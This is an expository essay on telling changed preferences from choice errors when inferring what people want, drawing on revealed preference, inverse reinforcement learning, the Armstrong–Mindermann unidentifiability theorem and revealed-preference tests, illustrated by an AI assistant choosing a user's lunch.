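# Telling a changed preference from a mistaken choice when inferring what people want

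## One reversed choice and its possible explanations

Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers infer what people want mostly from what they choose. This works when a person's choices are consistent, but when someone faces the same options twice and chooses differently, the observer has to work out why. The person may have made a mistake, may now want something else, or may never have wanted quite what the observer supposed. Economists need the answer to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and designers of software assistants need it because an assistant acts on an estimate of what the user wants.

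Suppose Ruth's AI assistant orders her lunch on Tuesdays from the same two dishes. One week she picks option A, lentil soup, and in a later week she picks option B, noodles. Next Tuesday she will be in meetings all morning, so the assistant will have to choose between the soup and the noodles for her.

Reversals like Ruth's are common. People offered the same two gambles again repeat their choice about 75–85% of the time, according to evidence cited by Chen and Liu in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a case closer to Ruth's. Ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of AI answers again, without seeing their earlier verdicts. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

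A *utility function* assigns numbers to options to rank them, so u(A) > u(B) means that Ruth prefers the soup (A) to the noodles (B). Nobody observes this function directly. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, points out that anyone who writes one down implicitly assumes that it came from observed choices. The basic rule for inferring utility from choices is *revealed preference*, which says that if Ruth took the soup when she could have had the noodles, she prefers the soup. Applying this rule to both weeks produces a contradiction.

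One way to explain the reversed choice is to add a *choice rule*, the process, including any biases, that turns the utility function into behaviour. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, writes this rule as a map from each menu and its context to probabilities over the menu's items. A *choice error* is a choice that departs from what the person prefers at the moment of choosing. The other explanation is a *preference change*, a change over time in the utility function itself.

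The choice rule that turns up most often is *noisy rationality*, also known as logit choice or Boltzmann rationality. It makes better options more likely, but not certain:

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / [exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B))]

The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly choices depend on utility. At β = 0, Ruth chooses each dish half the time. If β(u(A) − u(B)) = 2.2, she picks the noodles by mistake about one time in ten.

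Machine-learning researchers call the utility function a *reward function*, and they call inferring one from observed sequences of actions *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey IRL and an older, related field in economics. They mention a Google Maps model that recovered travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills and scenery from 110 million trips. They also describe a problem in both fields, that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. When this happens, the reward function is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions.

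### What may have happened between the two lunches

Ruth may simply have pressed the wrong button. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, a paper on why people contradict their own choices between gambles, count misreading, misremembering and hitting the wrong key as errors, and assume that they strike at random. On this account her utility function never moved. She will very probably take soup next time, and the assistant should order soup. (There is a catch: from two choices alone, nobody can tell which one was the slip. If her finger slipped in the first week, she preferred noodles all along and the assistant should follow the new choice after all.)

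A noisy evaluation is less of an accident because Ruth does weigh the two dishes, though the result varies a little each time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) similarly treats decisions as noisy versions of an underlying preference. Under noisy rationality, the probability that she takes the soup next Tuesday is the same as on the earlier Tuesdays. Her choice of noodles should shift the assistant's estimate a little but not reverse it. When Ruth is close to indifferent, it hardly matters which dish arrives. But near-random choices don't prove that she is nearly indifferent, since someone with a low β also chooses almost at random, even if they would enjoy one dish far more.

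Suppose instead that she no longer likes lentils. This is a preference change in the strict sense, so we would expect her to choose noodles next week and the week after. The assistant should follow her new preference. Birnbaum and Wan report from earlier experiments that people reverse their choices less often between sessions close together than between sessions far apart. Random errors at a constant rate would not produce that pattern, but gradual changes in tastes or circumstances would.

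Circumstances are the explanation that observers most easily overlook. Perhaps Ruth has always wanted noodles after swimming and soup otherwise, and the later Tuesday was a swimming day. If so, her utility function is stable but depends on something the assistant left out. Rawat and Rust explain that economists account for apparently random behaviour by supposing that the person follows a definite rule but the observer sees only part of what the rule depends on. Ruth's next choice will then depend on whether she has been swimming, so the assistant should follow the new choice only on swimming days.

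*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) found something like this among users of an AI system that writes research reports. After five months, eighteen users went back to four of their own queries and selected again which steps the system should take. Their new selections predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing scored about 0.5 on the study's main test. One user first asked for definitions of fall detection because these suited their audience, but later declined them, already knowing "what a fall is". Balepur and colleagues call this a changed preference, but in the terms used here it looks more like a missed circumstance, namely who was going to read the report. Another user had become "interested in solutions, not new insights", which is hard to classify without knowing whether the interest outlasted the query.

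Now suppose Ruth is allergic to peanuts and has read, wrongly, that the kitchen puts them in the soup. She will order noodles until somebody corrects her, then go back to soup. The assistant should tell her the soup has no peanuts and let her choose again, rather than quietly record a preference for noodles. Whether her order counts as a choice error depends partly on how the term is defined, since the order was right given her belief but wrong given the actual ingredients. Keeping false beliefs separate from slips is clearer because they need different remedies.

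Learning also changes a choice by changing a belief, but the new belief is more accurate. Suppose Ruth had never tried the noodles until she tasted a colleague's and found them better than she had imagined. She will keep ordering them, and the assistant should follow her new choice. It should also give her old soup order less weight, because she would have preferred the noodles even then if she had known what they were like. If her taste had changed instead, soup would have been the right choice in the first week.

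A false belief, a lesson learned and a changed taste would all lead Ruth to choose noodles next Tuesday, but the assistant should contradict her only if she is wrong about the peanuts. A system could therefore predict every one of her lunches and still be wrong about what she wants. Designers of assistants already face this problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests how assistants use what they know about people, requires them to notice an emerging preference while the signal is still small, instead of dismissing it as noise, and to let go of expired ones. Some of its expired preferences, such as car shipping and cruise planning, seem more like finished errands than changed tastes. Unlike a finished errand, which an assistant can drop for good, an old taste may come back.

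All of this assumes that Ruth has a preference between soup and noodles. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that people always have a preference when they rate language model outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on such ratings. They point to Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave answers that were close to random on several issues. They also cite evidence that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question draws their attention to. If Ruth does this with lunch, her next choice may depend on which dish comes first on the screen. The assistant would then have no stable preference to follow and could reasonably pick the cheaper dish.

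How researchers treat inconsistent people can affect their results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Some of the removed raters may have changed their minds, so this result does not show that they had no preferences.

### Taste, belief, price and menu

Economists have two more explanations that don't require a change in Ruth's utility function. If the soup now costs three pounds more, she may choose the noodles even though her tastes haven't changed. If the soup had sold out, we can't infer from her order how she ranks the two, because revealed preference compares a choice only with the other available options.

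In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists should always look for explanations of this kind. They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and compare them to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They call unstable tastes "a convenient crutch", and in their view an economist who attributes new behaviour to new tastes has stopped explaining it.

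Stigler and Becker's argument depends on defining utility over things people produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill, rather than over market goods. Take a person who likes music more the more he hears. He has a fixed utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. He produces M from listening time and a stock of musical know-how, and today's listening adds to that stock. As the stock grows, an hour of listening yields more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. He then consumes more of it, just as he would buy more of a good whose price fell. On Stigler and Becker's account, his taste hasn't changed and he has become better at listening, though an observer who counts only concerts would see a growing taste for music.

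They handle beliefs in the same way. In their model, someone who does not know whether berries are poisonous does not treat them as food, and advertising works by changing buyers' beliefs, whether correct or not, about what they get from a product. The examples of Ruth with the peanuts and Ruth with her colleague's noodles both fit this model easily.

It seems right, at least as a starting point, to check the price, the menu, the beliefs and the circumstances before concluding that a taste has changed. The claim that tastes are in fact stable is harder to assess. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. The worry is that it can fit any change in behaviour, because one can always add a factor to the utility function and suppose that the factor changed. If nobody can observe the factor, tastes count as stable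 only because the change has been given another name. Ruth going off lentils could be described as a fall in her "lentil capital", but the assistant would learn nothing from that description.

At least one test found evidence against the other half of the thesis, that people hardly differ. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experimental paper that borrowed Stigler and Becker's title, used their framework to examine attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between individuals.

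The assumption of stable tastes can also do harm when someone acts on it. Stigler and Becker use it to deduce that a heroin user who accurately foresees the consequences is better off than he would be if others prevented him from using the drug. A reader who thinks that heroin changes what people want, or that users misjudge it, has no reason to accept this conclusion, and the record of purchases could be the same whichever view is right.

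A workable compromise is to decide in advance which circumstances and beliefs to try to account for, and to call only what these leave unexplained a preference change. The label then depends partly on how much the observer measured.

### One equation, two unknowns

Can we at least estimate how often people choose by mistake and how often their preferences change? Suppose the assistant serves many people like Ruth and offers each of them soup or noodles once in each of two sessions. Let e be the *error rate*, the chance that a person's choice doesn't match their current preference. Let c be the *change probability*, the chance that a person's true preference differs between the two sessions. Assume that e is below one half and is the same for every person, dish and session, and that errors are independent of each other and of any change in preference.

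Start with the people whose preference stayed the same. Their two responses differ if exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability

k = e(1−e) + (1−e)e = 2e(1−e)

For people whose preference did change, two accurate responses differ. Two errors also differ, since each misreports the opposite preference. Only a single error hides the change. Their responses therefore differ with probability 1−k. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the reversal rate:

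r = (1−c)k + c(1−k)

Now let the assistant observe r = 18%. At least three quite different populations would produce it.

| Error rate e | Change probability c | Reversal rate r | Share of reversals with a true change behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 18% | none |
| about 0.053 | 0.10 | 18% | half |
| 0 | 0.18 | 18% | all |

In the middle row, c = 0.10, so the equation becomes 0.18 = 0.10 + 0.80k. This gives k = 0.10, and solving 2e(1−e) = 0.10 gives e ≈ 0.053. The last column, c(1−k)/r, is the chance that Ruth's preference really changed, given only that she reversed her choice. That chance is zero, one half or one, depending on which row is correct.

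Nor are these three rows special. The equation rearranges to

1 − 2r = (1−2c)(1−2e)²

and for every c between 0 and r there is an error rate that fits. More data does not help. With 100 people the assistant would know r to within about 7.5 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 to within less than one. It would then know very exactly which curve of (e, c) pairs it is on, and nothing about where on the curve. Neither e nor c is identifiable from choices seen once per session.

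When participants judged AI answers twice, 24 of the 75 comparisons failed to repeat. If all 24 were reversals (some may have been ties the second time), then r = 32%. Either a 20% error rate with no change in preference or a 32% probability of change with no errors would produce exactly that figure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also reports that "much better" judgements held up more often than "slightly better" ones (34 of 46 against 17 of 29), and it kept only the strong judgements for its model. Noisy evaluation would produce such a difference, but so would a small drift in taste, which would reverse close judgements first. With counts this low, the difference could also be chance.

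The two-bin arithmetic also overstates preference change, because c includes more than changed tastes. A swimming day, a rumour about peanuts and a tasting each change which dish Ruth picks without any error in her response, so in this record they count as preference change. The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumptions about errors. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* compares people's direct choices with the choices implied by the values they put on each option. Under its weakest assumptions about how people and their noise differ, stable preferences are consistent with much of the range of possible results.

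The assistant needs a second equation to determine e and c. Birnbaum and Wan get one by asking the same question twice within one short session and assuming that tastes don't change in between. The assistant cannot derive this assumption about people from Ruth's lunches. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour cannot by itself separate preferences from errors.

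## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Suppose the assistant knew what Ruth would order on every possible Tuesday, whether or not she had been swimming and whatever the soup cost. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it still could not work out what she wants without assuming something about how she chooses. More data would not help, because the observer in their proof already knows the person's behaviour and environment perfectly.

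They describe behaviour by a *policy*, π, which lists the action a person takes in each state of the world. A reward function R gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. They call the choice rule the *planner* and write it as p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the observed behaviour if

p(R) = π

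The observer knows the policy π and wants to infer the planner p and the reward function R. According to their Theorem 1, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour by itself therefore rules out no reward function, just as knowing that two numbers add up to ten rules out no value for the first.

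A statistician might hope to rank reward functions by how probable they make the behaviour. That probability is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

and it has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any behaviour comes in. So every method that infers preferences from choices contains a view about how people choose, even if its designers never wrote one down. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's point that nothing about what ought to be follows from what is, unless one adds a further assumption.

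### Five accounts of two lunches

Suppose Ruth chooses between soup and noodles for lunch on two Tuesdays, and neither lunch affects the other. The Tuesdays are the states and the dishes are the actions. Her policy is to order soup on the earlier Tuesday and noodles on the later one. Each row below gives a planner and a reward function that together produce exactly this policy.

| Planner | Reward on the earlier Tuesday (soup, noodles) | Reward on the later Tuesday (soup, noodles) | Ruth on this account |
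|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | wants nothing in particular |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | got what she wanted both times |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | got what she least wanted both times |
| Takes the better dish, then slips | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | prefers soup; the noodles were a mistake |
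| Takes the worse dish, then the better one | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | prefers noodles; the soup was a mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner contains Ruth's whole policy and does not depend on the reward function, which can therefore be empty. In the greedy pair, the planner is trivial and the reward function contains the policy, because it assigns 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to anything else. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward function of the greedy pair.

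The same negation works on any pair. If −p is the planner that treats R the way p would treat −R, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every account of a person therefore has a twin in which that person wants the opposite. The bottom two rows of the table are twins of this kind. With only two lunches, the twin is quite sensible. After a hundred soups and one bowl of noodles, it implies that Ruth ordered the wrong dish a hundred times and the right one once. Nobody would believe this, but it fits the record exactly as well as the ordinary account.

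Armstrong and Mindermann do not ask when a taste has changed. The extension to that question is not in their paper, though it needs nothing beyond their pairs. Give the indifferent planner a reward function that ranks soup above noodles on every Tuesday. It still returns the same policy, but now each order of noodles is a choice error. With any fixed ranking of the two dishes, every reversal must contain an error, because one of the two orders was for the lower-ranked dish. The greedy planner never errs, so if the reward function may vary over time, every reversal is a change of taste. (With a reward of zero everywhere, a reversal is neither, since Ruth has no preference to depart from or to change.)

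Explanations that mix changes and errors also work. If Ruth's ranking changes at any subset of her reversals and the planner errs at the others, the pair still returns π. In the two-session example, the assumptions about errors at least confined the assistant to one curve. Without them, any division of the reversals into errors and changes fits her behaviour.

Armstrong's earlier post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, describes an agent whose behaviour switches. Its entire algorithm is to press one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then press a second button until the observer presses the switch again. If its reward counts presses of the first button, the switch overrides what it wants, much as coercive brain surgery would. If its reward counts presses of the second button, the switch sets it free, as though from tiresome social obligations. If its reward moves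 from one button to the other along with the switch, the switch changes what gives it pleasure. All three interpretations fit the algorithm, and nothing further about the agent could show which is correct.

Suppose someone starts buying a product after seeing an advertisement. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a general version of this case with two planners, one rational throughout and one rational only until the intervention, and two reward functions, the original and one that matches the new behaviour. The observed behaviour rules out only one of the four combinations, the rational planner with the original reward, which would have predicted no change. The advertisement may have changed what the buyer wants, led the buyer to act against an unchanged preference, or (by an odd coincidence) taken over the buyer's choices in just the way that serves a new preference. The observer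 can tell from the reversal that something happened, but not whether it happened to the planner p or the reward function R.

How much could a wrong guess cost? Armstrong and Mindermann measure the cost by *regret*, the reward lost by following a given policy instead of the best one. They take over a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. If π is now the policy that the assistant itself follows, then

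max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out. In the simplest case, lunch, Ruth's preferred dish is worth 1 and the other −1, so ordering the wrong one gives a regret of 2, and the assistant cannot tell which one is wrong. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 under either ranking, which is half the maximum and the lowest regret it can guarantee. The theorem follows from the same symmetry as the twins. If R is the reward function for which the largest possible regret occurs, any policy's regrets under R and −R add up to at least that much, so at least one of them is half that amount or more. This is a worst-case bound, so the assistant cannot learn from it how likely the bad case is.

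### Ambiguities that more environments can remove

Ng and Russell knew of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL when they introduced the method in 2000. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Most of the ambiguities researchers have studied since are milder than the one in Theorem 1, because they arise even when the observer knows the choice rule.

The mildest ambiguity is the scale of the reward function. Adding a constant to the function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change the order of preference, so an assistant that only has to choose the better dish can ignore the scale.

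Choices with later consequences bring more serious trouble. Let γ be the *discount factor*, the weight a person gives to the next period relative to this one, and suppose the person is noisily rational about the total value of each action, including what it leads to. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s. Then for any function V of the state, the reward function

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a]

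produces exactly the observed behaviour, where E[V(s′) | s, a] is the average of V over the states that may come next. To check this, add the discounted future value γ·E[V(s′) | s, a] to the reward. The total value of the action is then log π(a|s)/β + V(s), and noisy rationality turns that back into π(a|s).

Since V is arbitrary, the reward function is ambiguous. The reward includes V(s) for the current state minus the discounted V(s′) of the next one. Over a long run these terms cancel except for the one at the start, which no later choice can affect. Machine-learning researchers call adding such terms to a reward *potential shaping*. The formula also works for every γ between 0 and 1, so behaviour does not reveal the discount factor either. Someone who keeps skipping the swimming pool may dislike swimming, or may care little about being fit next year.

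With V set to zero, the reward is the scaled log-probability of whatever the person does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use this case in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show that fitting a reward function can be equivalent to fitting the behaviour directly. This case closely resembles the greedy pair, because in both the reward function is a copy of the policy.

One remedy for these ambiguities, which goes back to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), is to use an anchor action, whose reward is already known in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) treats their result as the classic one for dynamic discrete choice, the economists' counterpart of IRL. If the analyst also knows γ and β, the formula for the anchor action has only one solution for V, and V then determines the reward for every other action.

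A second remedy is to watch the same person in different environments. Her behaviour and V may differ between them, but the formula must return the same R in each, which restricts V. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann note that Amin and Singh had already shown that, if a person behaves perfectly optimally, watching her across a rich enough class of environments determines her reward except for its scale.

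Observing Ruth in more environments does not necessarily get around Theorem 1. If the assistant follows her into a thousand new restaurants, her policy expands to include what she orders there, and so does each pair in the table. The indifferent planner includes the new orders, and the greedy planner's reward function assigns 1 to each of them. The remedies above work only because the analyst has already assumed how Ruth chooses.

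A smaller version of the original question remains even within these well-behaved models. In dynamic discrete choice, random-looking choices come from a private shock to each option's utility in every period. Machine-learning researchers often assume instead that the reward is fixed and the person randomises, as though variety carried a small bonus. Kang proves that, once the two models share a common scale, they imply the same probability for every choice and the same sequence of states, so they cannot be distinguished using any record of behaviour. In the economists' model, one unexpected order of noodles is a momentary change in taste, while in the other it is a random departure from a fixed taste.

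### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually pick the simplest, a habit called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this habit doesn't exclude explanations like Ruth ordering the wrong dish a hundred times, though it seems like it should. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

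The shortest compatible pair generates π when its planner is applied to its reward function, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for example, is little more than a loop that finds the largest number. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. The twin (−p, −R) adds no more than a couple of minus signs to (p, R), so it is about as simple.

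They also argue that the pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the degenerate pairs, because it has to state which departures are biases and how large each one is. For instance, people shown irrelevant digits from their own social security numbers change how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their verdict after hearing an argument, so any particular account contains information about whoever is judging.

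Armstrong and Mindermann point out several gaps in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. They address this by restricting the result to "reasonable" languages, roughly those in which the steps that build degenerate pairs are short. This definition assumes part of the conclusion, although ordinary programming languages do seem to meet it. Their claim that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture with qualitative support, since formally defining a "reasonable" pair would probably have solved the problem already.

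That conjecture is the weakest step in the argument. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. If Ruth chooses by applying some p to some R, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. Every degenerate pair would then contain that program plus a little extra code, so a search for the simplest pair would find the true one first. The best reply is that the true pair has to determine which of her choices are mistakes as well as predict them. This extra information makes the pair longer unless a short program can derive it from π alone. People have thought about human rationality for a very long time without finding such a program, which is evidence that none exists but not proof.

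One might also worry that the argument proves too much. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and let the laws of nature do nothing, and yet physicists go on trusting simplicity. The comparison is only partly reassuring. For predicting events, it hardly matters how a physicist divides them between laws and initial conditions. The assistant can already predict everything Ruth does, and the division is the very thing it lacks. (A physicist who wants to know what would have happened under other conditions does need the right division, so the two cases are not completely different.)

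These objections are weaker against the sign-flipped twin than against the degenerate pairs, because the twin doesn't depend on how complex the true pair is. The twin and the true pair differ by two minus signs, and which of them needs the signs depends on whether the language has "maximise" or "minimise" built in. Engineers often describe a machine as minimising a cost without meaning that the cost is its goal. A strict search for the shortest program would favour the pair without the signs. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability and the signs take ten bits, that pair starts out about a thousand times more likely, but this advantage comes from the choice of vocabulary and is not evidence about Ruth.

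Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent planner as simple as before, and the greedy and anti-greedy pairs also stay simple under one further assumption about how planners read reward functions. Some people have suggested requiring the planner p and the reward function R to be about equally complex. This excludes the three standard pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half the states and the greedy planner in the rest can still meet the requirement.

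### Looking inside the person

Theorem 1 concerns a person's behaviour, so a natural response is to look at something else, such as how the person arrives at a choice. Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes black-box knowledge, which is a complete map from a person's circumstances to their actions, from white-box knowledge, which is knowledge of the mechanism inside.

An example in the appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows why it matters how a person reaches a choice. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has exactly the right two cards. Bob has been betting as though he has them, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his manner, that he will. The two reward functions are exact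 opposites in this hand, but calling fits both.

If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to be maximising money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to please him. But this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning does represent that chance, and the variables in a brain are not labelled at all. Steven Byrnes, in an exchange with Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Writing that function raises the original problem again, though perhaps in an easier form.

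The assistant should usually ask Ruth whether the noodles were a mistake, but her answer is also behaviour, and the indifferent planner can account for it as well as her lunches. The answer counts as evidence only if the assistant assumes that she knows what she wants and will say so truthfully. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

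A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* proposed a weaker assumption than rationality, namely that people learn. Suppose a toddler repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If people drift towards what they prefer, the cupcake was the better option all along and the early choices were errors. This inference seems reasonable for the toddler but is riskier for Ruth, because someone who gradually goes off lentils would leave the same record as someone who gradually discovers that noodles are nicer. The learning assumption counts the old soup orders as mistakes in both cases, even though in the first case her tastes changed.

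### What an observer has to assume

Deciding what counts as a mistake or as a real preference requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about the reward function or the planner that cannot be inferred from observations.

People make such assumptions constantly. The earlier post uses the anchoring bias as its motivating example. When irrelevant digits raise the price someone will pay, almost everybody calls this a bias rather than an unusual taste for paying amounts that resemble a social security number. The purchases fit either reading. Similarly, someone who fails to reach a goal within their power need not have wanted to fail, although a strict use of revealed preference would imply that they did. Reading Alice's code as a plan for winning money is another such assumption. People often agree in these judgements, and Theorem 1 applies to human observers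 as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. The theorem doesn't show where these assumptions come from or guarantee that they are right.

The theorem still leaves room for inference if we add normative assumptions, such as noisy rationality with a positive β. This assumption excludes both the anti-greedy planner and the twin who orders the wrong dish a hundred times. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong, because it treats every mistake as random, while real biases are systematic. Since simplicity alone is too weak, they hope that some small set of assumptions between the two will make it possible to learn the rest from data. They mention an early attempt to learn the planner itself, starting from noisy rationality.

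An assumption that lets us identify a person's preferences at one moment may still not explain why they later reverse a choice, because it need not specify how long preferences last.

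## Reading inconsistent purchases as error or as changed taste

Economists often start by assuming that preferences never change. They can test this assumption on purchase records, because what a person can afford changes with prices. Suppose Ruth buys frozen soup and noodles. The two prices swap between the first week and the second, and so do the quantities she buys.

| Prices per portion | Cost of 3 soups and 1 noodles | Cost of 1 soup and 3 noodles | Ruth buys |
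|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: soup £2, noodles £1 | £7 | £5 | 3 soups and 1 noodles |
| Week 2: soup £1, noodles £2 | £5 | £7 | 1 soup and 3 noodles |

In week 1 Ruth spent £7 on the soup-heavy basket. She could have bought the noodle-heavy one for £5 and spent the other £2 on more food, so by revealed preference she strictly prefers the soup-heavy basket. By the same reasoning, her week 2 purchase implies that she strictly prefers the noodle-heavy basket, and no single utility function can rank each basket above the other.

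### The test for a fixed utility function

Write p_t for the prices in week t, q_t for the basket Ruth buys that week, and p_t·q_s for what basket s would cost at those prices. She reveals a preference for basket t over basket s if she could have afforded s when she bought t, that is, if p_t·q_t ≥ p_t·q_s. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions between such preferences, including those that only appear through a chain of several baskets. If a chain leads from basket t down to basket s, then GARP requires

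p_s·q_s ≤ p_s·q_t

In other words, basket t must not have been strictly cheaper than basket s on the day she bought s. Ruth's purchases violate this condition with a chain of one step, because in week 2 she paid £7 for one basket when the basket she had already ranked higher cost £5.

Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is exactly the right test. A finite record of purchases satisfies it if and only if some unchanging utility function makes every purchase the best that the person could afford. An equivalent condition, which is easier to adapt, is that one can find a number v_t and a positive number λ_t for each week such that, for every pair of weeks,

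v_s − v_t ≤ λ_t · p_t·(q_s − q_t)

Here v_t is the utility of basket t and λ_t is the utility of one more pound in week t. With diminishing returns, moving from basket t to basket s cannot raise utility by more than λ_t times the difference in cost. For Ruth, the two inequalities are v₂ − v₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and v₁ − v₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

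Passing the test is weak evidence of stable tastes. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) gives the example of a shopper whose ten grocery trips contain no contradiction. Ten trips may be too few to expose an inconsistent shopper. A change of taste can also go undetected. If Ruth had bought the noodle-heavy basket in week 1 and the soup-heavy one in week 2, she would have spent £5 each time, and the other basket would have cost £7. She could not have afforded the alternative in either week, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two baskets. She might have gone off noodles between the two weeks or just responded to the prices.

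### How large a mistake

If Ruth's tastes are fixed, at least one of her purchases was a mistake. *Afriat's efficiency index* measures how serious the mistakes are. Suppose we infer that she prefers basket t to basket s only when s would have cost at most a fraction f of what she spent on t. The index is the largest f at which her purchases are consistent with each other. In both of Ruth's comparisons, she spent £7 when the other basket would have cost £5, so her index is 5/7, or about 0.71. Her purchases fit a fixed utility function if we allow that she may have wasted up to £2 of every £7 she spent.

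The *Houtman–Maks index* is instead based on the smallest number of purchases that one must discard for the rest to satisfy GARP. For Ruth this number is one, and discarding either week 1 or week 2 works. If week 2 is discarded, the remaining data imply that she prefers the soup-heavy basket, and if week 1 is discarded, they imply that she prefers the noodle-heavy basket.

Both indices are useful summaries of inconsistency, but neither contains any information about its cause. Suppose Ruth made the first purchase five weeks running and then the second purchase for another five. Her efficiency index would still be 5/7, and the Houtman–Maks method would discard half of her shopping, although a single change of taste would explain all of it. (Methods that count preferences instead of discarded purchases would find two here.)

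Even if every contradiction comes from an error, the indices are poor estimates of how often errors happen. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proves that with enough data Afriat's index settles at a value that depends on which errors are possible, not on how frequent they are. One very wasteful purchase can lower it. Varian's version, which allows a different fraction for each purchase, depends on what the person truly likes, so two people with the same error rate can get different scores. The Houtman–Maks count is too low on average. Discarding every error would leave a consistent record, so the count can't exceed the number of errors, and it misses errors that cause no contradiction.

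Dembo proposes estimating the error rate e directly. He assumes that a person has one fixed ranking of the options. Each observed choice is the best option on the menu with probability 1 − e, and otherwise a random draw from the menu. Errors are independent, and e is below one half. Two correct choices cannot contradict each other, so every contradictory pair contains at least one error. Dembo draws a network in which each choice is a point and a line joins any two choices that contradict each other. He then uses the number of lines at each point to identify likely errors and estimate e. The method also works for menus without prices, such as a list of dishes.

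Dembo applied it to a laboratory experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 47 people repeatedly divided money between risky assets. The middle half of them had estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5%. Dembo also proved that, with any positive error rate, a violation of GARP becomes almost certain as the number of choices grows. We should therefore expect a long record of choices to violate GARP even if the person's tastes never changed.

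The estimates depend on tastes staying fixed, which is more plausible over one experimental session than over a year of shopping. Suppose Ruth bought the soup-heavy basket for seven weeks and then, after a real change of taste, the noodle-heavy one for three. Each late purchase contradicts seven early ones, while each early purchase contradicts only three late ones, so the late purchases look like errors and her error rate looks like 30%. These counts don't include the order of the purchases. Dembo suggests checking whether the flagged errors are related to anything else recorded at the time, and the date would be a natural candidate. If all the supposed errors come at the end, a change of taste is the better explanation.

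### How large a change of taste

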